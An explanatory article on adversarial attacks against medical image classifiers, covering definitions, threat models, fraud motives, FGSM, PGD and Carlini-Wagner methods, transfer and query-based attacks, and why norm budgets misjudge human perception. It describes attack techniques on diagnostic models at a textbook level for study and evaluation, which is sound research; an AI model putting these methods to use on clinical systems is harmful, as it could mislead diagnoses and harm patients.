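# Text-guided adversarial attacks on medical image classifiers, and why norm budgets misjudge what people see

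## Diagnostic image classifiers and what counts as an attack on them

An adversarial attack on a medical image classifier is a deliberate alteration of a scan that makes the classifier give a wrong answer, although a clinician would still read the scan correctly. According to *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), a policy article in *Science*, researchers first formally described such inputs in 2004, when they studied how spammers got past filters. About ten years later, researchers found that neural networks trained to recognise photographs were similarly vulnerable, even to changes too faint for people to notice. Medical classifiers use the same kinds of network.

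Most research on these attacks limits how much the attacker can change an image by using a norm, a formula that reduces the difference between two images to one number. The attacker chooses the norm and keeps the number below a fixed ceiling, called the norm budget and written ε (epsilon). This number is a poor guide to what a person can see. A newer group of attacks replaces pixel noise with a diffusion model, an image generator that produces a picture by removing noise step by step. The attacker runs the scan through the model and steers the output, often with text, towards a picture that still looks like an ordinary scan but that the classifier gets wrong.

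### From pixels to a diagnosis

A computer represents a chest X-ray as a grid of brightness values. A classifier is a function that takes this grid and returns a probability for each disease it covers. The function contains millions of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) uses two kinds of classifier. Binary classifiers return a single probability, such as the probability that the patient has atelectasis (lung tissue that has lost its air). Multi-disease classifiers return 15 probabilities, which need not add up to one because a patient can have several diseases at once.

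Turning a classifier's probability into a decision requires a threshold. Pal and colleagues used 0.5 in the binary case. For the 15 diseases, they chose each threshold separately, using images set aside for this purpose, to maximise the F1 score, which balances the share of positive predictions that are correct against the share of diseased cases the classifier detects. An attacker only has to move the score across the threshold. If the threshold for a disease is 0.2, lowering the score from 0.25 to 0.15 is enough to make the classifier miss it. The AUROC, a common measure of performance, does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the classifier scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

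Training needs a measure of how wrong an answer is, and this measure is the loss. Write y = 1 if the disease is present and y = 0 if it is absent, and let p be the probability that the classifier gives. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is then

L = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p).

For a patient who has the disease, the loss is about 0.11 when the classifier predicts p = 0.9 and about 2.30 when it predicts p = 0.1, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

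The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, each measuring how fast the loss would change if one number changed slightly and the others stayed fixed. During training, those numbers are the weights, and the training program moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the slopes for the pixels, and moves each pixel in the direction that raises the loss. The total rise is approximately the sum, over all pixels, of slope times change. A small 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels, so many changes, each too slight to notice, can add up to a different diagnosis. The effects of random noise of the same strength mostly cancel out because its changes do not follow the slopes.

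### The definition, and who judges the diagnosis

Let x be the original scan, y its correct diagnosis, x' the altered scan and f(x') the classifier's decision on it. Then x' is an adversarial example of x if f(x') differs from y *while y is still the correct diagnosis for x'*. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, gives essentially this definition, but also assumes that the classifier was right about x. In his version, an "oracle" gives the correct answer. In practice the oracle is human experts or an accurate physical measurement, and he adds that the average person does not qualify.

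Much of the literature uses a looser definition. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) lists three in common use, which differ in what they compare the classifier's answer with. Suppose the original X-ray shows a lung nodule and the classifier finds it, but reports no nodule after the image is altered. If c(x) is the true diagnosis of x, the three definitions sort two such cases as follows.

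| Definition | Condition | Faint noise added, nodule still there | Nodule erased from the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x') ≠ f(x) | counts | counts |
| Corrupted instance | f(x') ≠ c(x) | counts | counts |
| Error region | f(x') ≠ c(x') | counts | does not count |

In the right-hand column the classifier has made no mistake. There is no nodule in the picture any more, and it reported none. Only the error-region definition registers this, because only that definition looks up the true diagnosis of the altered image. (It is still a little wider than the definition above: it would also count a picture into which someone had painted a nodule that the classifier then missed.)

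The prediction-change and error-region definitions of an attack rarely disagree for small alterations. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) notes that they coincide when the altered image looks the same as the original to the humans who supply the ground truth and the classifier was right about the original. They may disagree when the alteration can be large, as it can with a diffusion model. Researchers usually cannot run the error-region test because nobody has labelled the altered images, so they use the original image's label instead.

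Pal and colleagues also use the corrupted-instance rule. In their binary experiments, an attack succeeds when the score lands on the wrong side of 0.5 for the original label. They acknowledge that an attack can pass this test trivially by changing how the disease looks, and that computed measures of image similarity cannot establish whether the diagnostic content has survived. So they also asked clinicians to read the images. This step is necessary because the clause "y is still the correct diagnosis" requires a medical judgement, and without one a success rate only shows that the classifier's output changed.

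Clinicians can also disagree about the correct label. Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* that even specialist radiologists differ on well-defined tasks. A borderline mole may have no settled label y to preserve, and reviewers would have very little to object to if an attacker picked such cases.

### Visible, natural, and still the same diagnosis

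Descriptions of altered scans as "imperceptible" or "realistic" run together three properties:

- Perceptibility is whether a viewer can tell the altered image from the original under stated viewing conditions.
- Naturalness is whether the altered image, seen alone, passes for an ordinary scan.
- Label preservation is whether the correct diagnosis is the same after the alteration.

If a generator replaces a tumour in a chest X-ray with healthy-looking lung, a radiologist who has never seen the original will find nothing odd about the result. The image is therefore natural, but it does not preserve the label, because the diagnosis has changed. *Jekyll* (2021) describes similar attacks, with visible changes meant to mislead medical professionals as well as models. Such a forgery could do a patient great harm, but it is not an adversarial example, because the classifier labels the altered image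 correctly. By contrast, a garish sticker in the corner of a retinal photograph preserves the label but is not natural, since anyone can see that it isn't part of an ordinary scan.

Reader studies (experiments in which clinicians interpret images under controlled conditions) also test one property at a time, and it is easy to mistake a result about naturalness for a result about something else. In a study that *Radiology* published in March 2026, 17 radiologists looked at 264 X-rays, half of them made by AI. According to The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists*, only 41% of the radiologists spotted the synthetic images before they knew the study's purpose. Once they knew, they told real from fake with an average accuracy of 75%, where guessing would give 50%. SciTechDaily's *Even Doctors Can't Tell These AI X-Rays Are Fake* adds that accuracy ranged from 62% to 78%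 on chest X-rays from a diffusion model called RoentGen. These results concern only naturalness, because the radiologists had no originals to compare with and a fully synthetic X-ray has no original patient whose diagnosis it could preserve or lose.

Readers' accuracy varied more on mammograms. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, tested adversarial images on both a diagnostic model and human readers. According to the law firm Reed Smith's summary of what appears to be the same study, five radiologists judged whether mammograms were real or fake, with accuracies between 29% and 71%. Some manipulations of this kind target the cancerous region itself, so it is also doubtful that the original label still applies.

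### What the attacker knows, wants and can reach

A threat model states the assumptions about what an attacker knows, what they want, what they may change and where they can change it.

The main distinction in what attackers know is between white-box attacks, in which they have the model's weights and can compute gradients directly, and black-box attacks, in which they do not. In a 2018 preprint, Finlayson and colleagues retrained ResNet-50, a standard network pretrained on ordinary photographs, for three tasks: detecting diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, pneumothorax (air trapped between lung and chest wall) in chest X-rays, and melanoma in close-up skin images. On clean images, the AUROCs were 0.91, 0.94 and 0.86, respectively. White-box pixel noise reduced accuracy to 0% and the AUROC to 0.000 on all three tasks, meaning that every diseased case scored below every healthy one.

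For the black-box attack, Finlayson and colleagues computed the noise on a separately trained network and then gave the altered images to the target. Accuracy fell to 0.01% on retinal photographs, 15.1% on chest X-rays and 37.9% on skin images. These drops are still severe, but the attack assumed knowledge of the target's architecture, which the substitute network shared. Finlayson and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that most successful medical systems at the time adapted one of a few public networks. They judged the noise imperceptible from their own inspection and reported no reader study.

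An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. The two are the same when a classifier has only two possible answers, but not when it checks for 15 diseases. In that setting the labels can mislead. Pal and colleagues call their multi-disease attack untargeted, but it succeeds only if the classifier misses every disease that was originally present, whatever else it predicts. A missed disease and a false alarm have very different consequences for a patient, so studies need to state the direction of the error along with the rate.

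Norm budgets assume a limit on how much an attacker may change an image, and security researchers have questioned that assumption for years. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) reports that a search found no compelling example of a real product or service that an attacker would have to fool with an *indistinguishable* change. Attackers often benefit from subtlety, but if a subtle change fails, they can try a cruder one or start from a different image. Borji makes a related point about systems that run at scale, where nobody looks at the inputs. This argument is perhaps harder to make in medicine than in most fields, because a radiologist often does look at the images and auditors may examine them afterwards. Even so, an auditor checks whether a scan looks ordinary and supports the diagnosis, and seldom has an untouched original to compare it with.

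The last assumption is about place. An attacker could interfere:

- before capture, for example with a printed patch on the camera lens, which alters every image and leaves no trace of tampering in the computer system;
- in the scanner or its software, before the image reaches the archive;
- in the hospital's image archive, or on the way from the archive to the classifier;
- in the copy that a hospital sends to an insurer or a regulator, whose own software reads it.

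An attacker needs digital access to a scan to tailor faint noise to it, but can use a patch without that access by optimising it in advance over many images and positions. In tests by Finlayson and colleagues, white-box patches reduced accuracy to below 1% on every task. Accuracy was between 67.5% and 92.1% with patches taken from real images that the model had classified with high confidence, so covering part of the image could not alone explain the drop.

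The definition excludes two related kinds of sabotage. The first is data poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the images the model learns from. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* distinguishes this from evasion, the manipulation of inputs to a trained model. The second is output tampering, in which an attacker with enough access can change the classifier's output directly without altering the image. *Medicine in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists this alongside interference with sensors and stored data.

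### Motives, and the record so far

The 2019 *Science* article by Finlayson and colleagues gives the fullest account of why someone would attack a medical classifier, and most of it concerns money. It starts from American medical billing, where providers try to maximise payments, insurers try to minimise them, and fraud is, by the article's figure, a $250 billion industry. An insurer might, for example, pay for the removal of a mole only if a melanoma classifier has confirmed the need. A dishonest clinic could first send in pictures of other patients' moles. If the insurer then checks that each picture belongs to the right patient, the clinic could alter the genuine picture instead, because an adversarial change need not disturb the features that identify the patient.

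Other motives in the article are less plainly criminal. If the regulator lets an algorithm measure the result of a drug trial, the company running it could add noise to the post-treatment scans, and might justify this as only helping a useful drug get approved. A doctor convinced that a patient needs an opioid could word the record so that an insurer's risk model approves the prescription. A dermatologist could tilt the camera to an angle that happens to change the classifier's answer, which is hard to call fraud. The 2018 preprint adds the case of an insurer that must cover eye surgery after a positive reading and could alter mildly positive images to reduce the number of operations.

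These cases are hypothetical, as Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge, and each depends on an insurer, regulator or hospital giving real weight to a model's reading. They do document related behaviour, above all "upcoding", which means billing for a more expensive service than the one performed. This behaviour is decent evidence that people will game an automated check to get paid, but weaker evidence that they would use gradient-based image noise to do it when easier kinds of fraud are available.

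In 2019 the *Science* article stated that cutting-edge adversarial attacks had "yet to be found" in health care. News and web searches up to October 2026 found no confirmed adversarial attack on a diagnostic system in clinical use. The one contrary claim is in AI Security Wire's *Incident Report*, on a website that names no author. It describes an attack on a chest X-ray system at an NHS trust in the East of England, which it says was confirmed in May 2026. The report identifies neither the trust nor the vendor, and the searches found no independent report of the event, so it cannot count as a documented case.

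Cybersecurity specialists at the 2026 European radiology congress in Vienna relied on laboratory research when they discussed how images can be used to manipulate AI, according to Behrends in *Poisoned pixels, phishing, prompt injection*. The hospital incident they described was the 2021 ransomware attack that shut down the Irish health service's computers after someone opened a phishing email.

The lack of reported attacks is only modestly reassuring. *Medicine in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* warns that delayed reporting and official secrecy can keep emerging threats out of the published record, and regulators' files and incident databases may hold cases that never reached the press. A competent attack on borderline scans would also be hard to notice, because to the hospital it would look like occasional classifier error.

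## How pixel attacks with a norm budget are made

An attacker uses the gradient of the loss to decide which direction to push each pixel. How far each pixel may move depends on the budget ε and the norm.

### Three norms

Let δ be the list of pixel changes, so that the altered scan is x' = x + δ, and let brightness run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define the three norms in common use:

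- L0 is the number of pixels that change at all.
- L2 is the straight-line distance between the two images: square every change, add the squares and take the square root.
- L∞ ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single pixel.

An L∞ budget therefore lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε. Which of two changes counts as smaller can depend on the norm. Turning one pixel of a 224-by-224 image from black to white gives 1 on all three norms. Changing all 50,176 pixels by 1/255, one grey level in an 8-bit image, gives L0 = 50,176, L2 ≈ 0.88 and L∞ ≈ 0.004. Carlini and Wagner do not say which norm is best, and they accept that none matches human perception perfectly.

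Most of the medical studies use L∞. Their ε values can be compared only if they use the same brightness scale. Many networks take pixels rescaled from −1 to 1, where ε = 0.02 is about 2.5 grey levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, it is about 5.

### One step along the gradient

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It treats the loss as a straight-line function of the pixels near the original image. If gᵢ is the slope at pixel i, then for a small change

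L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ.

Each pixel adds its own term to the sum, and the only restriction is that δᵢ lies between −ε and ε. The most that pixel i can add is ε|gᵢ|, which the attacker gets by raising the pixel by the full ε if its slope is positive and lowering it by ε if the slope is negative. Doing this everywhere gives

x' = x + ε · sign(g),

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε Σ|gᵢ|. A pixel that hardly matters moves as far as one that matters a great deal, because under an L∞ budget one pixel's movement uses up none of another's allowance. Under an L2 budget the pixels share a single allowance, so the best change is proportional to the slopes: δ = ε g / ‖g‖₂. In either case the program then clips any pixel that has left the valid brightness range, a step that *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) spells out.

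FGSM needs only one gradient computation. For logistic regression, where a weighted sum of the pixels determines the probability, no other change within the budget does more damage than FGSM's. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and with ε = 0.25 the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. This budget is large, at a quarter of the brightness range, but people can still read digits altered by this much.

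### Why many tiny changes add up

Consider a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of 50,176 pixels, where every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. Let ε be 1/255. If the attacker moves each pixel by one grey level in the direction of its weight's sign, every pixel adds 0.01/255 to the score. The total is

50,176 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 1.97.

Now suppose that the directions are random. The positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so the expected total is zero and its typical size (the standard deviation) grows only with the square root of the number of pixels:

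√50,176 × 0.01 / 255 = 224 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 0.009.

The first change moves the score 224 times as far as the second, although their L0, L2 and L∞ norms are identical.

Suppose the score is the log-odds of disease, log(p / (1 − p)). A patient with probability p = 0.70 has a score of 0.85. An aligned change in the harmful direction lowers the score to −1.12, a probability of about 0.25. A typical random change leaves the probability between 0.698 and 0.702.

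For an image with n pixels and weights of average magnitude m, the score moves by εmn, while the L∞ norm stays at ε regardless of image size. An attacker can therefore move the score further on a larger image if the weights do not shrink as n grows, though training does not guarantee that they won't.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks behave almost like weighted sums because designers favour nearly linear components, which make networks easier to train. Their main evidence is that such a crude attack works at all. In one case, an ε equal to the smallest step in an 8-bit image was enough to change how GoogLeNet, a network trained on photographs, classified a picture.

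Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, ran what amounts to the random-direction experiment on medical images. They shuffled adversarial noise by moving each pixel's change to a random position, which preserves the amount of noise but destroys its match with the slopes. On chest X-rays, FGSM noise with ε = 0.02 (on the −1 to 1 scale) lowered the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.55, while the shuffled noise left it at 0.75. On microscope images of lymph nodes, FGSM noise lowered the AUROC from 0.87 to 0.56, and shuffled noise left it at 0.87. Shuffled noise only began to do real harm on retinal photographs with larger budgets. At ε = 0.06 it lowered the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.73, so part of the damage at that strength came from a degraded picture.

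### Many steps, and the smallest sufficient change

FGSM relies on slopes measured at the original image. In a deep network the slopes change as the image changes, so by the end of a full step of ε many pixels may be moving the wrong way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and measures the slopes again after each one. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, give the procedure, which runs as follows:

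1. Add random noise between −ε and ε to each pixel of the scan.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move each pixel by a small step α in the direction given by the sign of its slope.
4. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, put it back at the edge of the allowed range. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

The basic iterative method (BIM) is similar to PGD but leaves out the random start. Ma and colleagues ran PGD for 20 steps of ε/10, which is enough for a pixel to cross from one edge of its range to the other. They ran BIM for 40 steps of ε/40, so a pixel could reach the edge only if its slope kept the same sign throughout. Researchers choose these settings, and a poor choice can make a vulnerable classifier look robust.

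FGSM and PGD both take the budget as given and do as much damage as they can within it. Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round and looked for the smallest change that is sufficient. For the L2 norm, *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) writes their attack as

minimise ‖x' − x‖₂² + c · f(x'), with f(x') = max( max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ(x') − Zₜ(x'), −κ ).

Here t is the wrong class the attacker wants, and the Zᵢ are the network's raw scores before it converts them to probabilities. While another class scores higher than t, f is positive, and reducing f narrows the gap. Once t leads by κ, f stops falling, and the attacker can improve the attack only by making the change to the image smaller. An image made with κ set to zero is barely misclassified, and raising κ makes the network more confident in the wrong class.

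The constant c sets how much weight misclassification gets relative to keeping the change small. If c is too low, the search leaves the scan nearly untouched and the attack fails. The change is larger than necessary if c is too high, so the attacker tries several values. To keep pixel values in the valid range of 0 to 1, the program searches over unrestricted numbers w and sets x' = ½(tanh(w) + 1).

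In the linear example, lowering the patient's probability from 0.70 to a threshold of 0.5 takes a shift of 0.85 in the score. The smallest L2 change that does this moves every pixel by 0.43 of a grey level. FGSM with a budget of one grey level moves each pixel more than twice as far as necessary.

The L∞ version needs a different penalty because the largest change in an image is usually at a single pixel, so penalising it directly gives gradient descent a signal for only that pixel. Carlini and Wagner penalise every pixel whose change exceeds a threshold τ. For L0, they run the L2 attack repeatedly to narrow down the set of pixels that have to change.

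"CW" can mean a different attack in a medical study. Ma and colleagues use the label for PGD with f in place of the cross-entropy loss. That attack works within a fixed budget, so its results do not measure the smallest change needed to cause a misclassification.

### How small a budget is enough on medical images

Ma and colleagues ran white-box attacks on ResNet-50 classifiers for the same three tasks as Finlayson and colleagues. At ε = 1/255 the accuracies were:

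| Task | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | 91.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Chest X-rays | 94.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Skin images | 87.6% | 30.0% | 0.4% |

On chest X-rays, ε = 0.3/255 was almost as damaging. Accuracy fell to 16.3% with FGSM and 0.6% with PGD.

These numbers are striking, but the set-up weakens them. The chest X-ray classifier was poor even on clean images, with an AUROC of only 0.61, compared with the 0.94 that Finlayson and colleagues reached for the same disease. High accuracy with such a low AUROC probably means that most of the test images came from healthy patients and the classifier usually labelled them healthy. If so, the attack mostly produced false alarms, and we can learn little from it about how easily an attacker could hide a collapsed lung.

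The other problem is that an 8-bit image cannot store a change of 0.3 of a grey level, so saving the altered scan in that format would round the attack away. Ma and colleagues scaled their images to run from −1 to 1 without stating which scale ε refers to, so even 1/255 may mean only half a grey level. An attacker can avoid the rounding by feeding numbers straight into the network, and might also avoid it with files that store more than 8 bits per pixel. Otherwise, the result at 0.3/255 is better read as a measure of how sensitive the network is than as a practical attack.

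Recent findings on chest X-rays are less uniform. In a 2026 review, Pal and colleagues describe classifiers as still vulnerable to established attacks, to a degree that varies with the architecture. Some vulnerability remains even after developers train a network on adversarial examples, and a single noise pattern can work on many X-rays. By contrast, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *CoRPA*, tested seven leading chest X-ray models from a medical imaging challenge and report strong resilience to conventional attacks among them. How convincing that result is depends on how strong the attacks were.

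### Are medical models more fragile?

Ma and colleagues conclude that medical classifiers are much easier to attack than classifiers of ordinary photographs. They compare their own budget of 1/255 with the more than 8/255 that attacks on photographs often need. The comparison is uneven because their attacks were untargeted, while the photograph figure comes from another group's targeted attacks, which must meet a stricter condition. Networks trained on photographs can also fail at tiny budgets. Carlini and Wagner made one misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

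Ma and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference, one of which is texture. They mapped which regions of an image affected the loss most and found that these regions were larger in some medical images than in photographs, so a small change can have an effect in more places. But they show this for only a handful of images, and they concede that photographs can have complex textures too.

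They put more weight on the second explanation, that ResNet-50 is too large for the task. They argue that an oversized network trained on a simple task develops a loss that rises steeply around each image. When they plotted the loss around individual images, they found it much steeper for medical ones. The plots fit this explanation but don't isolate network size as the cause, because all five of their medical classifiers were ResNet-50s and they had no smaller network to compare.

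One of their own results is also hard to reconcile with the idea that an easy task makes a large network fragile, since a harder task should then make it less fragile. When they went from two classes of chest X-ray to three and then four, accuracy under PGD at 0.3/255 fell from 0.56% to 0.30% and 0.08%. They take this as evidence that more classes make attacks easier, which may be true and could be masking an effect of network size. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) cites the same experiment as showing that vulnerability falls with more labels, but the results show it rising.

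Bortsova and colleagues doubt that medical systems are very easy to attack in practice, because without access to the target's weights, they had to make the noise visible before it did severe damage. I would limit that objection to some kinds of network, because their experiments include a clear exception, described below.

### Attacks without the model's weights

Noise made on a substitute network does not always transfer to the target. Bortsova and colleagues measured how much transfer depends on how similar the two networks are. They used Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, and split each training set in half by patient. The table gives the target's AUROC at ε = 0.02, averaged over FGSM, PGD and both architectures, for networks trained from random starting weights.

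| Substitute network | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture, same data | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same architecture, other patients | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Different architecture, same data | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different architecture, other patients | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

Pre-training on ordinary photographs made attacks transfer better between networks on two of the three tasks. When both networks were pre-trained and shared an architecture, the AUROC on retinal photographs fell from 0.94 to 0.00, with noise that Bortsova and colleagues judged almost imperceptible. On chest X-rays it fell from 0.78 to 0.31. The researchers favor the explanation that pre-trained networks keep some of the features they learned from ordinary photographs and therefore make similar mistakes. The effect persisted between different architectures,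 so identical starting weights cannot be the whole cause. On lymph-node images, where pre-training did not improve accuracy, it made attacks transfer less well.

A hospital with little data of its own is likely to start from a pre-trained network, which may leave it most exposed to attack. Bortsova and colleagues trained retinal classifiers on about 3,900 images and attacked them using substitute networks trained on other patients. The AUROC of the pre-trained classifiers fell from 0.88 to 0.13 when the substitute had the same architecture. The AUROC of those trained from random weights fell only from 0.61 to 0.60, but they performed poorly even before the attack. The earlier black-box results of Finlayson and colleagues came from conditions that favoured the attacker, since their substitute shared the target's architecture, pre-training and data.

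Other attackers query the target classifier directly. If it returns probabilities, they can estimate the gradient by making many small changes to the image and measuring how the score changes. If it returns only the final diagnosis, they can start with a heavily altered image that the classifier already gets wrong and blend it with the original scan. A binary search finds the blend at which the diagnosis flips, which lies on the classifier's decision boundary. They then look for other points on the boundary that are closer to the original, and repeat the search.

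Each trial uses a query, so a system that limits or logs queries could make the attack slow or easy to notice. On breast ultrasound, an attacker can save queries by starting with a coarse binary search and switching to a finer one, and by using the breast's anatomy to restrict where the search changes the image.

### Checking that the attack was any good

An attack can fail because the classifier is robust or because the researcher ran the attack badly. Defensive distillation, a retraining method, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's stronger attacks succeeded against it on every image. A test with any particular attack can therefore only put an upper limit on robustness.

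Bortsova and colleagues repeat a useful check from the wider literature, which is that an iterative attack with access to the weights should do better than a one-step attack. It should at least do no worse at the same budget, because PGD with no random start and a single step of size ε is FGSM. Similar reasoning gives two more checks. Enlarging the budget should never help the classifier, since every image allowed under the smaller budget is still allowed. An attack made directly on the target should also do at least as well as one transferred from a substitute.

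Ma and colleagues' results pass the first check easily. The check does not apply to the transfer experiments by Bortsova and colleagues, where FGSM beat PGD on retinal photographs (AUROC 0.44 against 0.56 at ε = 0.02). PGD follows the substitute's slopes more closely, and some of that extra precision may not help against a different network.

Ghamizi and colleagues' experiments fail the other two checks. They attacked chest X-ray classifiers covering 18 diseases, usually with 25 steps of PGD, and measured how often the classifier's top-ranked disease was still correct. This figure rose from 3.84% to 8.06% as the budget grew from 0.5/255 to 4/255. They suspect that 25 steps were too few for the larger budgets. The transfer results also suggest a weak attack. Against a network trained on several datasets combined, noise made with the network's own weights lowered the figure less (to 4.78%)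 than noise made on another network (to 2.25%).

A second cause may be that PGD was used to raise the loss across all 18 diseases, not specifically to displace the top-ranked one. When Ghamizi and colleagues instead steered the classifier towards diseases that rarely occur together with the original prediction, the figure for one network fell from 13.78% to 2.69%. If both attacks had the same budget, the first failed to produce many errors that the budget allowed.

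Their claim that a 100% success rate for PGD on chest X-rays is "far from true" therefore goes further than the evidence. They also don't report the same measure for clean images, so a reader cannot tell how much of the low accuracy the attack caused.

Their review of 16 peer-reviewed studies of chest X-ray classifiers from 2018 to 2021 is more persuasive. Each study used only one chest X-ray dataset, nine tested only one architecture, and nine reduced the problem to two classes. Fourteen used potentially strong attacks but ran them with very few steps and small budgets. Only five considered an attacker without full access to the model.

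The same doubts apply to the resilience that Rafferty and colleagues report. Ordinary training gives little protection against a well-run PGD attack, so if a network withstands a PGD attack, either something else protects it, such as training on adversarial examples, or the attack had too few steps or too small a budget. Researchers can distinguish the two by varying both settings. The attack's success rate should level off as the number of steps grows, and it should approach 100% as ε approaches the full brightness range, because the attacker may then submit any image.

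## What a norm measures and what people see

The argument that a norm budget is a poor guide to what people see has four steps:

1. Researchers set a norm budget to guarantee that a change is imperceptible.
2. Two changes with the same norm can differ greatly in visibility.
3. Some changes with a very large norm are practically invisible.
4. So no fixed budget draws the line where viewers do.

### What the budget is supposed to guarantee

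Researchers seldom defend the assumption that a small norm means an invisible change. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 of them, each with more than 100 citations, measured attacks with pixel norms. About a fifth of the 27 took for granted that norms match human perception well, half used norms because earlier papers had, and the rest gave no justification. Norms are also practical. Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, point out that a search for an adversarial image may involve thousands of trials. A computer can compute a norm for each almost instantly, but nobody can ask a person to judge that many images.

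In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) treat the budget as a limit meant to preserve the image's meaning, and with it the correct label. This is a weaker requirement than invisibility, because a visible change can leave the diagnosis the same.

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that a small norm is neither sufficient nor necessary for an image to look like the original. It would be *sufficient* if every image within the budget looked like the original, and *necessary* if every image that looked like the original were within the budget.

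The conclusion in step 4 is strongest when the budget has to include every change that viewers would miss and exclude every change they would notice. A researcher who needs only sufficiency can lower ε until no change within the budget is visible. But the smaller budget also leaves out many changes that viewers would miss, and a classifier that withstands every attack within the budget may still fail on those.

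### The same norm, very different pictures

The table gives the norms of five changes to a 224-by-224 greyscale image, in grey levels from 0 to 255.

| Change | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel raised by 2 | 50,176 | 448 | 2 |
| Stripes one pixel wide, alternately +2 and −2 | 50,176 | 448 | 2 |
| Stripes eight pixels wide, alternately +2 and −2 | 50,176 | 448 | 2 |
| A 10-by-10 patch raised by 44.8 | 100 | 448 | 44.8 |
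| A single black-to-white vertical edge moved sideways by one pixel | 224 | 3,816 | 255 |

Raising every pixel by 2 gives an L2 norm of 2 × √50,176 = 2 × 224 = 448. The patch has 100 pixels, so each can rise by 448 / √100 = 44.8 for the same norm. The first image is very slightly brighter overall, and few people would notice without the original next to it. The second has a pale square, which is obvious on any fairly even background.

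An L∞ budget of 2 would rule out the square, so this example shows a problem only with L2. The two sets of stripes show a problem with all three norms. Both sets have the same value in each norm, but from a normal distance the broad stripes are much easier to see than the fine ones.

In a more drastic example, Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change with an L2 norm of 19 on their scale. They compared the result with a copy of the original to which they had added random noise of the same norm, and the goldfinch was still visible in that copy.

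A large norm can go unnoticed when the whole picture moves sideways. After a shift of one pixel to the right, each pixel has the value that its left-hand neighbour had before, so it changes by the difference between the two. The L2 norm of the shift is about 224 times the typical (root-mean-square) difference between neighbouring pixels. If that difference is 10 grey levels, the norm is 2,240, five times that of the pale square. The L∞ norm is the largest difference between neighbours, found at the sharpest edge. In an X-ray, the metal letter that marks the patient's left or right side could bring it close to the maximum. If the patient stood a millimetre further to one side for a second X-ray, the norms would be similarly large, but no radiologist would call the second image a manipulation of the first.

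Sharif and colleagues report the norms for two photographs that a classifier got wrong after they were slightly shifted or rotated. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed, the L2 norm was at least 15.83 out of a possible 55.43, and the L∞ norm was at least 0.87 out of 1. These distances are far outside the usual budgets, so training against small-norm attacks gives little reason to expect protection against such shifts and rotations. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) describes networks hardened against L∞ attacks as still vulnerable to small rotations and shifts.

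Whether people notice a shift depends on how they view the images. A viewer who sees the original and shifted images side by side will probably miss it, but one who flicks between them on the same screen will see the whole picture jump. Sharif and colleagues did not test viewers on shifted images, so the third step of the argument relies on how the examples look. That is probably enough evidence for a one-pixel shift, but not for every rotation or distortion an attacker might try.

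### Detail, texture and brightness

A norm does not depend on where the changed pixels lie or what surrounds them. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, object that norms leave out the spatial relationships between pixels and give every change equal importance. Human vision depends on both the position of a change and its surroundings, through at least three mechanisms.

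The first is contrast sensitivity, which varies with the size of the detail. Vision scientists measure it by showing people a striped pattern and lowering its contrast until the stripes disappear. They describe fineness in cycles per degree, the number of light-dark pairs that fit into one degree of the visual field (about the width of a little finger at arm's length). People are most sensitive at roughly 2 to 5 cycles per degree. They need more contrast to see coarser stripes, and much more to see very fine ones.

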